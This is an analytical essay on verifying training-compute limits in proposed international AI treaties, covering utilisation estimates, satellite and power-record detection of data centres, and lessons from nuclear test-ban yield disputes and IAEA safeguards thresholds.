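Suppose 10,000 H100s have been busy for 90 days and their owner declares a single run of 10^25 FLOP. That implies a utilisation of 13%. The owner's engineers may have been inefficient, or the chips may also have done other work, and inspectors cannot tell which from a count of chip-hours. This is a serious objection to a treaty whose trigger is a FLOP figure.

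Baker and colleagues reply that the owner should have to explain any extra chip time. The verifier assumes that the declared work was done efficiently, calculates how long it should have taken, and asks the owner how the chips were used the rest of the time. At 50% utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 10,000 H100s about 23 days, so the owner would have to account for the other 67 days. An honest but inefficient developer might fail this test. To prevent that, the verifier could help developers improve their efficiency, perhaps with compensation, although some governments would object to giving a rival technical help.

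The uncertainty is also bounded. Training runs commonly achieve about 50% utilisation, and none can exceed 100%, so an estimate that assumes 50% is too low by at most a factor of two. If the verifier does not know the number format, the estimate could be off by another factor of two. Errors of this size would matter in a dispute over a run just below the limit, but they matter much less when choosing the limit, because the drafts differ by a factor of a thousand.

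A more direct solution would be for chips to count their own operations. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters that do this, but they are meant for finding faults, and Ansari considers them too easy to manipulate for use between adversaries. A secure version would take leading chip companies between 18 months and four years to develop, according to one estimate he cites, and another four years to spread widely enough.

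Inspectors could also work on site. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that they work alongside the staff of laboratories and data centres, question employees and examine the hardware by hand. It compares hiding an unapproved run from them to taking off from an airport without the controllers noticing. The comparison seems plausible for a large run at a site the inspectors know about.

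### The facilities nobody declares

Koopmanschap and Barten examined the sites inspectors do not know about. They sorted the measures in eight proposals for AI agreements or their verification under three problems: keeping monitored facilities from breaking the rules, keeping new chips out of unmonitored facilities, and finding facilities that are already hidden. For each problem they asked how small a facility could get before the available measures stopped working. They call that size, or the equivalent compute threshold, the enforcement breaking point.

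There is no clear threshold below which monitoring facilities stops working. A lower threshold means supervising more facilities, which is more expensive, but each chip is as easy to watch as before. If every other method fails, inspectors can have the power cut off and confirm that it stays off.

Governments can also manage the supply of new chips while so few companies can make them. In the worst case, governments could halt production. If dangerous models eventually needed only simpler chips, someone might build a secret factory, but it would still be bigger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

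The system fails first at hidden facilities, which also get less attention than monitored ones in the eight proposals. By Koopmanschap and Barten's classification, six include satellite surveillance, while the other two, Aguirre's essay and the paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues, contain no measure for finding hidden sites.

Analysts find data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs large cooling towers or chillers, yet it fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so such a small building with so much cooling equipment stands out. A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket. One with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container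 with nothing distinctive on the outside.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite detection is reliable above about 10 MW and degrades sharply below that. Their main evidence is an image classifier by Joshua Clymer, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample contains nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range. The perfect detection rate above 10 MW also doesn't account for false alarms, which could occupy inspectors in a country with millions of commercial buildings.

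Electricity records can also help investigators find large data centres. One estimate puts the number above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough that investigators could check them one by one. There are an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and the smaller ones are harder to pick out because millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power.

Another approach is to trace chips through sales records. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to small and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. However, identifying a chip's owner does not establish where the chip is. Epoch AI's survey of data centres, which covered only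 large ones, had located 15% of the chips.

Staff may be a better source of evidence than satellites. Baker and colleagues point out that a large violation would involve many people who could report it, including those who build and maintain the data centre. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for its Gemini models. Smaller projects have fewer potential witnesses, and the number will fall further as AI takes over more of the engineering.

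These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide. They acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 rests on a single open analysis, which shows that a facility of that size can be detected but doesn't establish the smallest size that can be. Intelligence agencies may well detect smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten also left out consumer graphics cards, legal and political obstacles, and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

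### What a facility at the edge of detection can train

The breaking point is a number of chips, whereas a treaty threshold is usually a number of FLOP. To connect the two, take a facility with 10,000 H100s, each with a maximum speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 50% utilisation for 90 days:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 5 × 10^18 FLOP per second

90 days = 7.8 × 10^6 seconds

5 × 10^18 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 4 × 10^25 FLOP

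The result scales with the number of chips. The last column gives Koopmanschap and Barten's findings for a facility that nobody is trying to conceal.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Training compute in 90 days | Detection from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | Reliable |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | Mostly reliable, chiefly by satellite |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | Difficult, because the cooling equipment looks ordinary |
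| 100 | 0.1 MW | 4 × 10^23 FLOP | No distinctive outward sign |

A facility at the edge of reliable detection can thus reach four times a limit of 10^25 FLOP in three months. It could reach 10^26 FLOP in under eight months, and Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than that. A prohibition at 10^27 FLOP, which two of the drafts propose, would be much harder to break undetected. The same facility would need more than six years to exceed that limit, and a facility that could exceed it within a year would be large enough for satellites to find.

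The MIRI draft's prohibition threshold of 10^24 FLOP is at the other extreme. A training run on a thousand H100s could exceed it within weeks, in a building that would probably go unnoticed in satellite images. Finding such sites would therefore depend on declarations, sales records, informants and intelligence agencies. A low threshold would still have some value, since most companies would obey the law and a government that cheated would risk exposure. But it would give rival states less assurance of each other's compliance than a high threshold could.

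Verification also gets harder as algorithms improve, because the threshold falls and inspectors must find smaller facilities. Distributed training, which spreads one run over several sites, could also make each site less conspicuous. Barnett suggests that governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, though this would require more intrusive searches.

Governments also need time to react after they find a violation. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI between two rivals, either of which could secretly break it. As available compute grows during the pause, a secret project takes less time to reach the frozen frontier, and the other side has less time to respond. In one example, cooperation can be sustained only through month 18.9. Different assumptions would give a different month, but the time to respond can be very short even with present hardware.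 Ten thousand H100s could exceed the MIRI draft's limit in a day or two, probably before an inspection team could reach the site.

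## Nuclear test limits from 150 kilotons to zero

Rival governments have tried before to enforce a limit on something they could only estimate from a distance. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 3 July 1974, banned underground nuclear tests with a yield, or energy release, above 150 kilotons. A 1963 treaty had already banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. One kiloton is roughly the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the 150-kiloton limit was about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. For most of the sixteen years after the 1974 signing, the two governments argued about whether the Soviet Union was keeping to the limit.

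### Why 150 kilotons

The 150-kiloton limit came out of a hurried negotiation. Nixon and Brezhnev could not agree on limits for their missile forces and wanted something to sign at the summit. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he arrived in Moscow. Overnight, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger insisted on at least 150, and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the offer before the Soviet side had replied.

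Experts thought that seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could monitor any of the three levels, so the choice did not depend on verification. Van der Vink and Paine think the United States most likely chose 150 kilotons because it interfered least with the American weapons programme. The limit also removed a possible Soviet advantage. Very large tests in Nevada damaged buildings in Las Vegas, whereas the Soviet Union was thought to have tested up to about 3,000 kilotons on an Arctic island.

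The limit took effect only in 1976, because the two governments first wanted to finish a companion treaty on peaceful explosions. The delay gave them almost two years to test the large designs they would need later, and the United States tested prototypes with two to seven times the permitted yield. An AI treaty with a delayed start would encourage developers to rush in the same way. The MIRI draft, for example, lets people keep using models that predate it, which gives developers a reason to finish large training runs early.

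The companion treaty, signed in May 1976, covered explosions for purposes such as excavation, so that neither side could pass off a weapons test as engineering. It capped each explosion at 150 kilotons and any group of simultaneous explosions at a combined 1,500.

### Sharing data and forgiving small breaches

The 1974 treaty confined tests to designated sites and came with a protocol on exchanging data. According to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, each side was to describe the geology of its test sites, including the rock's density and water content, and give the exact location of each test afterward. Each side would also disclose the yields of two tests in every geologically distinct area, so that the other could compare them with its own seismic records. This exchange would have settled much of the later argument, but it was due only on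 ratification. The calibration data did not arrive until June 1988, and the US Senate did not consent to ratification until 1990. Both governments said they would observe the limit in the meantime.

The negotiators also had to allow for accidents, because weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly. At Soviet suggestion, the two sides agreed that one or two "slight, unintended breaches per year" would not violate the treaty, but their understanding did not define "slight". Either side could ask for consultations about such breaches. American officials added that they would examine each one for signs of a deliberate attempt to exceed the limit.

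AI developers need this kind of allowance less, since they can count operations during a run and stop before the limit. But the verifier's estimate would still be uncertain, as it was for nuclear tests.

### How to estimate a yield from far away

An underground explosion sends waves through the earth, and seismometers thousands of kilometres away record them. The fastest are compression waves, called P waves. Seismologists convert a station's recording into a magnitude:

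magnitude = log₁₀(A ÷ T) + B

Here A is the size of the largest ground movement in the first few seconds, in nanometres, T is the duration of one cycle of the wave in seconds, and B corrects for distance. Seismologists average the results from many stations, then estimate the yield from a straight line fitted to earlier tests of known yield:

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield)

The logarithm makes the yield estimate sensitive to small errors in magnitude. With Nevada's values of a and b, an error of 0.1 in magnitude changes the estimated yield by about 30%.

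The United States had fitted its line mainly to its own tests in Nevada, and this caused a larger error. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the P waves' energy. The rock under the main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, is colder and transmits them well, so a Soviet test produced a stronger signal than an American test of the same size. American scientists had seen this effect in 1965, when they exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska, where the rock is also cold. The Nevada formula put its yield at 300 kilotons.

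Later cooperation between Russian and American seismologists made it possible to fit a separate line for each site. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) gives these:

Nevada: magnitude = 3.87 + 0.86 × log₁₀(yield)

East Kazakhstan: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.77 × log₁₀(yield)

Suppose the Soviet Union tests a device of exactly 150 kilotons in Kazakhstan. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so

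magnitude = 4.45 + 0.77 × 2.176 = 6.126

An American analyst who applies the Nevada line to that signal gets

log₁₀(yield) = (6.126 − 3.87) ÷ 0.86 = 2.623, or about 420 kilotons

So a legal test appears to be nearly three times the limit. If the analyst subtracts 0.35 from the magnitude, a correction that independent seismologists used in the 1980s, the estimate falls to about 165 kilotons. Subtracting half as much gives about 260 kilotons. These figures are illustrative, because the Nevada line was fitted to tests below 150 kilotons and the constants the US government used were secret.

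### Accusations of cheating

When the 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force began to report Soviet tests well above it, and the Carter administration later protested privately. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel agreed that its estimates needed a correction for geology. To be sure of never underestimating a Soviet test, it recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested. As a result, legal tests near the limit could look like violations. From 1981 to 1990, American administrations repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

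The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, reviewed the evidence in 1988. It reported yield estimates, made with the correction of 0.35, for the six largest Soviet tests in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. They averaged about 150 kilotons, and the highest was 161, or 176 from P waves alone. With a smaller correction, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had estimated yields above the limit, but so did about as many American tests when the same method was used. If a country tests right up to a limit, about half of those tests will appear to exceed it.

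The argument in Congress centered on the phrase "factor of two", which officials used to describe the uncertainty in seismic estimates. It means that if a country sets off many explosions of 150 kilotons, 95% of the estimates will fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and half will fall between about 118 and 191. In 1987 the Defense Department told senators that a test estimated at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", have had a yield as high as 300. That made it sound as if the Soviet Union could safely test at twice the limit.

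The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that the chance of a 300-kiloton test registering as 150 or less was under 1 in 40. The chance of two such tests both registering that low was about 1 in 1,600, and for three it was about 1 in 64,000. A country that cheated would also risk an error that could make a 300-kiloton test look like 450.

This reasoning applies only to random errors, which vary from test to test. A systematic error, such as the one from geology, affects every test at a site in the same way, and a country that knew its rival was underestimating its yields could exploit that. The remedy is to calibrate by measuring explosions of known yield at the site.

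The defence officials had a serious point, because a country could exceed 150 kilotons and stay close enough to the limit that nobody could prove a violation. The congressional study itself estimated that a reading would have to reach about 180 or 190 kilotons before a violation seemed likely. Defense Department witnesses also argued that illegal tests of 300 to 450 kilotons would have been useful, since most Soviet intercontinental missiles by then carried warheads of around 500 kilotons. But the Soviet Union would have gained little from an occasional test slightly over the limit, and the evidence for larger tests was weak.

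American officials also tightened the standard of proof. In 1974 they had accepted an uncertainty equivalent to a factor of about 2.5 in the statistics used later. By the late 1980s they wanted a factor of 1.3, the accuracy claimed for a new measuring system that the Reagan administration favoured. Many observers thought the administration had chosen the standard to suit the equipment. Negotiators of an AI treaty could guard against this by agreeing in advance how much error they will tolerate in estimates of training compute.

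### The joint experiment of 1988

The new system, called CORRTEX, worked at the test site. Engineers drilled a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lowered a cable into it. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and instruments at the surface recorded how fast the cable shortened. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave, so this rate could be used to estimate the size of the explosion. But a one-metre error in the distance between the cable and the bomb could change the estimate by 50 kilotons. The congressional study concluded that seismic methods would be about as accurate as CORRTEX once the Soviet site had been calibrated.

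Van der Vink and Paine, who are openly critical of the Reagan and Bush administrations, argue that some officials liked CORRTEX because it could not catch secret tests and because debating it used up time that might have gone towards a complete ban. CORRTEX has to be prepared before a test, so it only works on tests that are known in advance. Van der Vink and Paine quote a former Pentagon official who described the strategy this way after leaving the government, which makes the charge hard to dismiss.

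In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear test on its territory, in Nevada in August and in Kazakhstan in September. CORRTEX measured the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the 150-kiloton limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers measured it at 140 kilotons, the planned yield. The American ambassador to the talks said the yield was clearly below the threshold and that neither side had a problem with it. After years of accusations based on readings like these, both governments accepted that a measurement slightly above 150 kilotons did not prove a violation. The experiments also confirmed the geological bias between the two sites.

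A new protocol followed in June 1990. Besides seismic monitoring, it provided for on-site inspection of tests with a planned yield above 35 kilotons and shock-wave measurement of those above 50 kilotons. The yield limit stayed at 150 kilotons. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes to the success of the joint experiments. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test seven weeks earlier, so the protocol had little to regulate on the Soviet side.

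### Proposals for a lower threshold

The 150-kiloton limit did not reduce the number of tests or stop either side from developing new warheads, so supporters of arms control wanted to lower it. In August 1986 and May 1987, the US House of Representatives voted to cut off money for tests above 1 kiloton if the Soviet Union also stopped them and accepted monitoring. The 1986 measure was dropped when the administration agreed, before that year's Reykjavik summit, to send the existing treaties to the Senate.

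How low the limit could be set depended mainly on how well a state could conceal a violation. A state could explode a bomb in a large underground cavity, which might weaken the signal by a factor of up to 70, and blame the remaining tremor on blasting at a mine. The congressional study described what monitors could do at each level.

| Test yield | What monitors could do, as of 1988 |
|---|---|
| Above 10 kilotons | Detect and identify tests with high confidence, since a cavity large enough to hide one was impractical. |
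| 1 or 2 to 10 kilotons | Monitor a limit of about 5 kilotons, in most experts' view, with stations inside the Soviet Union and strict rules on large industrial blasts. |
| Below 1 or 2 kilotons | Detect many tests, but with no agreement that they could tell a muffled one from a mine blast or small earthquake. |

The study also described a way to lower the limit in stages. The two countries could start at 10 kilotons, which they could already monitor, and build a network designed for 1 or 2 kilotons. After some years of operation, they would know what the network could detect and could lower the limit to match. The 1974 threshold had not been based on what instruments could detect.

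The study also advised against setting a limit just below a yield at which tests become much more useful, because small violations would then matter most. It added that a factor of two matters less at low yields. At a limit of 100 kilotons, it covers a range from 50 to 200 kilotons, but at a limit of 1 kiloton it covers only 0.5 to 2 kilotons, and a cheat may gain little within that range.

### The choice of zero

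Negotiations on a complete ban began in Geneva in 1994. The nuclear powers at first wanted to keep very small tests, which their laboratories used to check the safety of warheads, but they disagreed about how large these tests could be. American officials favoured a limit equivalent to about four pounds of TNT. Russia is usually said to have wanted around ten tons, and France considerably more. A limit that suited one country's laboratories was of little use to another's, and states without nuclear weapons saw any allowance as permission for the nuclear powers to keep developing theirs.

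In August 1995, France and then the United States endorsed a limit of zero, and the other nuclear powers eventually accepted it. Acronym's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) describes how the five recognised nuclear powers settled much of the treaty's scope and verification among themselves, leaving other states to press their views in the preamble.

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". This wording removed the hardest technical question of the previous twenty years, which was how to estimate an explosion's yield given the rock beneath the test site. Monitors can establish a violation by showing that a nuclear explosion of any size took place. The ban on "any other" explosion also closed the loophole for peaceful nuclear explosions.

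But zero is no easier to verify than a small number, because tests can still be too small to detect. The congressional study had accepted this in 1988 but argued that a complete ban could still be worthwhile if its benefits outweighed what a state might gain from undetected tests. The treaty also doesn't define "nuclear explosion". The United States interprets the treaty as allowing subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but do not start a self-sustaining chain reaction. These are very hard to distinguish from the outside from an illegal test with a yield of a few pounds.

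### The monitoring network and the treaty in 2026

The treaty's monitoring system has more than 300 stations around the world. Seismometers detect ground waves, underwater microphones detect explosions at sea, and other sensors pick up low-frequency sound in the air. Some stations also sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can prove that an explosion was nuclear. The system was designed to detect explosions of about 1 kiloton anywhere, and in many regions it can detect smaller ones. In 2006, while still unfinished, it detected North Korea's first test, which yielded less than a kiloton. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) adds that governments have their own sensors, that the capabilities of the American ones are mostly classified, and that earthquake monitoring networks also contribute.

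The treaty is not in force. The Geneva conference required consensus and could not reach it, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September 1996. To take effect, the treaty needs ratification by 44 named states, including every state with nuclear weapons. The US Senate refused its consent in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna, announced that with Tonga's ratification in 2026 every Pacific state had ratified, but Tonga is not one of the 44. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported that money problems were threatening the monitoring.

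Disputes about cheating have also returned. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, and President Trump accused Russia and China of already doing so. Russia and China deny it, according to Lederer (2026) in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. IPPNW, an international association of doctors opposed to nuclear weapons, maintains in *30 years later* (2026) that every signatory is complying. The public seismic record may be unable to show whether tests far below a kiloton have taken place.

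### What carries over to training compute

Joint calibration would transfer well to AI. Two governments could each train a model of known size while the other's inspectors measured power use and network traffic, then compare the inspectors' compute estimates with the true total. This would reveal systematic errors, such as a wrong assumption about how efficiently the other side uses its chips, before anyone based an accusation on them. A compute treaty could also copy the 1990 protocol by requiring closer inspection of runs above a planned size set well below the legal limit.

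Other parts of the comparison fail because a nuclear test produces seismic waves that cross borders within minutes. The two powers could therefore comply with an unratified treaty for fourteen years while monitoring each other from a distance. A training run produces no such signal. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing, so an AI treaty would need inspectors or instruments on site from the start.

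The need for repeated tests also protected the test limit. A weapons programme would probably need several tests to exploit illegal yields, and each one raised the chance of exposure. A compute limit would not have this protection, since a developer might need only one prohibited run and can copy the resulting model as often as it likes. Even a method that catches 39 out of 40 violations would be less reassuring if the one it missed could produce a superintelligence.

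Better training methods would also tend to make lower compute limits necessary, without making small training runs any easier to detect. Nuclear test limits were easier to lower in this respect, because better seismology made the lower limits enforceable. But the 150-kiloton cap also constrained weapons designers less over time, as missiles became more accurate and designers learned to predict large yields from smaller tests.

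States could give up nuclear explosions entirely because they had little civilian use for them, but AI training has many civilian uses, and the arithmetic is the same in a small medical model as in a large general one. A limit of zero is therefore harder to apply to AI, though it is appealing because the proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand. A ban on training all "frontier" models would still need a number, or some other test, to identify them. Zero could work for a whole facility during a pause, since inspectors can confirm that a data centre has no power without estimating FLOPs. A licensing treaty would let most data centres keep running, so it would still need a number.

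## Nuclear trigger lists and significant quantities

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 resembles a licensing treaty more closely than a test ban does, because it lets civilian nuclear work continue under inspection. Its members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, the inspections and bookkeeping that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Governments use a list of materials and equipment to decide which exports need safeguards. The IAEA bases how closely it inspects a plant on a set quantity of nuclear material, very roughly the amount needed for one bomb.

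### A phrase the treaty left undefined

Under Article III.2 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members may export nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce plutonium and enriched uranium, to a state without nuclear weapons only if the nuclear material involved is under safeguards. The treaty does not define "especially designed or prepared". A uranium centrifuge clearly qualifies, but a valve for a centrifuge plant might not. Every exporting country had a commercial reason to read the phrase more narrowly than its competitors did.

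Fifteen supplier states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on a common reading of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's export rules. They wrote one memorandum on materials and another on equipment, which together became known as the "trigger list" because exporting a listed item triggers safeguards (Zangger Committee, 2026). If a company wants to sell reactor parts to a country outside the treaty, the company's government must first make sure that the IAEA will safeguard the nuclear material in that reactor.

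The committee is informal, and its decisions do not legally bind anyone. Members change the list by consensus, notify the IAEA and apply the new version through their own export laws, so the treaty never needs amending. They updated the list thirteen times between 1978 and 2025, not counting a correction of minor errors. Most updates added equipment or detail. The latest, in November 2025, clarified that the list covers exports of heavy water and deuterium only when they are for use in a reactor.

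The procedure is easy, but it has not always been quick. The February 1984 revision added detail on gas centrifuges to reflect technical developments of the preceding decade. Consensus also gives a veto to each of the 39 members, which include the United States, China and Russia.

### Dual-use goods after Iraq

A second club, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, published its own guidelines in 1978, with a trigger list taken largely from Zangger's. It did not meet again until 1991. That year, after the Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?* explains that much of the programme's effort had gone into buying dual-use items, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. The guidelines did not cover these items, so a country that could not import a centrifuge might still be able to import the machine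 tools and steel to make one. Iraq used dual-use items to build equipment that was on the trigger list.

Twenty-seven states adopted a separate dual-use list in Warsaw on 3 April 1992, after what the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1992) called a year of intensive negotiations. A British minister told Parliament that July that the states intended to apply the list by the end of the year (Hansard, 1992). This was fast, but they started only after a scandal, even though Britain had known as early as 1976 that Pakistan was buying uncontrolled dual-use goods for its nuclear programme.

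Governments decide on each sale of an item on the dual-use list by looking at the buyer and the likely use. A sale does not automatically lead to inspections, because an item such as a machine tool may go to a car factory, where there is no nuclear material to inspect.

### The same list inside a legal agreement

In 1997 the IAEA's Board of Governors approved the Model Additional Protocol, a template for agreements that give inspectors more information and access. Under these agreements, states must report exports of listed equipment. To avoid negotiating a new list, the drafters copied the suppliers' trigger list as it stood in 1995, and the protocol still uses that version.

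Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations of the Model Additional Protocol Annexes*, compared the Nuclear Suppliers Group's trigger list with the copy annexed to the protocol. The suppliers had reached the fourteenth revision of their list by 2019, but the copy had never changed. It lacked ten later additions, including neutron detectors and special valves for enrichment plants. The protocol has a simplified procedure for amending the annex, but nobody had used it. Sevini and colleagues suggest that some governments may resist an update because they fear having to change their laws.

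The suppliers' list changed partly because the setting is informal, but also because the suppliers are a smaller group that already wants export controls, whereas the IAEA's members include states that have stayed out of the group. Still, the comparison suggests that if an AI treaty needs a list of controlled chips, referring to a list that another body keeps current may be safer than copying that list into an annex. Even a well-kept list lags somewhat. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) reported that the IAEA published the group's decisions from 2023, 2024 and 2025 together, on 21 April 2026.

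### What a significant quantity governs

Safeguards agreements under the treaty aim at the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but they do not define those terms either. In 1975 the IAEA set up a group of outside experts, known as SAGSI, to advise it on safeguards. Putting numbers on such terms was among the group's first tasks, according to *SAGSI*, a paper by Carlson, one of its former chairmen. The group delivered its figures in 1977. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran 2005) points out that the group described them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections.

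The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the making of a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out, allowing for losses in manufacturing. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. For uranium, it depends on enrichment, the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. A significant quantity of highly enriched uranium (20% or more) contains 25 kg of uranium-235. Uranium below 20% needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, and a significant quantity of it contains 75 kg of uranium-235.

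At each plant, IAEA inspectors aim to be able to conclude that nobody diverted one significant quantity or more during an accounting period. Smaller diversions that add up to that amount within the period also count. A compute treaty could apply the same rule to developers who split one large training run into many small ones.

Inspectors also have a goal for how quickly they should detect a diversion. By default, it is one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for material in used reactor fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. Cochran found the one-month goal puzzling because the IAEA itself estimates that a prepared state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days.

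Standard safeguards agreements cover all nuclear material in all peaceful activities, so a state must declare 7 kg of plutonium, which is less than a significant quantity, just as it must declare 70 kg. A state can ask for exemptions, for example for gram quantities in instruments, but these are limited. Under most compute proposals, by contrast, a developer has no duties below the threshold.

### Eight kilograms or one

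Critics have argued for decades that the figures are too high. The best-known critique is *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed for Pure Fission Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran and Paine, 1995), from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. The Nagasaki bomb used 6.1 kg of plutonium and exploded with a force of about 20 kilotons. Cochran and Paine estimated that the same design with 3 kg would still yield one kiloton, and that a skilled designer could get that yield from 1 kg. The United States had tested bombs with similarly small amounts of material in 1951. Cochran and Paine called on the IAEA to cut its figures roughly eightfold, to 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

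Part of this dispute is about what counts as a bomb. Cochran and Paine themselves estimate that a 20-kiloton weapon made with simple technology needs 6 kg of plutonium, which is close to the IAEA's 8 kg after some allowance for losses. The official figure therefore fits a beginner's copy of the Nagasaki bomb, while their lower figure fits a small weapon by an able designer. Their case for planning around the small weapon is stronger, because a one-kiloton explosion in a city would be a catastrophe and safeguards also apply to countries with experienced engineers, such as Japan and Germany.

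Other specialists were divided. In newspaper reports from 1994 that Cochran and Paine reprint, the physicist Richard Garwin favoured lowering the plutonium figure to 4 kg or somewhat less. Carson Mark, a former head of weapons design at Los Alamos, doubted that terrorists could manage with less material and called a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake". *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) reports that the US Energy Department uses 4 kg for its own purposes.

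### The IAEA's reasons for keeping the figures

The IAEA's head of safeguards replied to the two critics in September 1994. He wrote that the agency had reviewed the figures repeatedly, weighing the physics, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of inspections, and had not found enough reason to change them. He added that inspectors have some chance of noticing a diversion of any size, including one below 8 kg.

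The agency's spokesman, David Kyd, was blunter, telling The Wall Street Journal that the IAEA had known for some time that the figures were too high. "We are in the hands of our member states," he said. "They set the benchmarks." He estimated that accounting for smaller losses could easily double the $68 million a year that inspections then cost.

By 2021 the IAEA was emphasizing its inspection methods more. A spokesman told Al Jazeera (*Iran nuclear deal*) that inspectors could now detect in time the diversion of less than one significant quantity. Henry Sokolski, whose research centre had just called the significant quantity figures "dangerously obsolete", replied that some of those methods depend on the Additional Protocol, which Iran had not joined.

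Carlson's history of safeguards suggests a better defence of keeping the current significant quantity, though he does not offer it as one. For years the IAEA applied the same routine everywhere, so its inspectors spent most of their time in the countries with the largest nuclear industries and too little where the risk was high. Carlson considers finding undeclared activities the hardest task. A lower significant quantity would mean more frequent inspections of large declared plants but would do little to help inspectors find a secret one. With a limited budget, it may be sensible to keep a poor number and spend the money on searching for undeclared activities.

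### How a planning figure becomes fixed

The significant quantity has stayed the same since 1977, although it should be easy to change because it is not in the treaty and experts proposed it as a provisional guideline. The Zangger Committee, by contrast, has revised its trigger list repeatedly.

Significant quantities are harder to revise than export lists, largely because the whole inspection schedule depends on them. Moore calculates that cutting the plutonium figure from 8 kg to 4 kg would require inspections about twice as often. The IAEA is chronically short of money, so its members would have to pay more to fund the extra inspections of their own facilities. By contrast, adding a valve to an export list affects the few companies that sell such valves.

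Measurement is a further obstacle. Cochran and Paine describe a simplified plant that makes reactor fuel from plutonium. Each year about 15 kg of plutonium gets stuck in the pipes and machinery, and the operators can measure this residue to within about 10%. The uncertainty grows by 1.5 kg a year:

after five years: 0.1 × 15 kg × 5 = 7.5 kg

With a significant quantity of 8 kg, inspectors begin to worry after about five years, when the plant's operators can no longer rule out that a bomb's worth of material is missing. With 1 kg, they would worry within the first year, and the operators would have to shut down and clean out the equipment. Cochran and Paine take this as proof that the present figure hides a danger. Marilyn Meigs of BNFL, a company that extracted plutonium from used fuel, argued against lowering it in The New York Times. She said that refitting every plant to measure smaller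 amounts would be so expensive that nobody would do it, and suspected that the proposal's real aim was to close her industry down.

Some plants cannot meet even the existing figure. Cochran notes that a plant extracting plutonium from used fuel typically fails to account for 0.5% to 1% of the plutonium it handles. For a pilot plant processing 80 tonnes of fuel a year, containing about 800 kg of plutonium, that is 4 to 8 kg, and some commercial plants are ten times larger. A lower figure would reflect the risk at such plants more accurately, but adopting it would also put on record that inspectors cannot rule out a diversion there.

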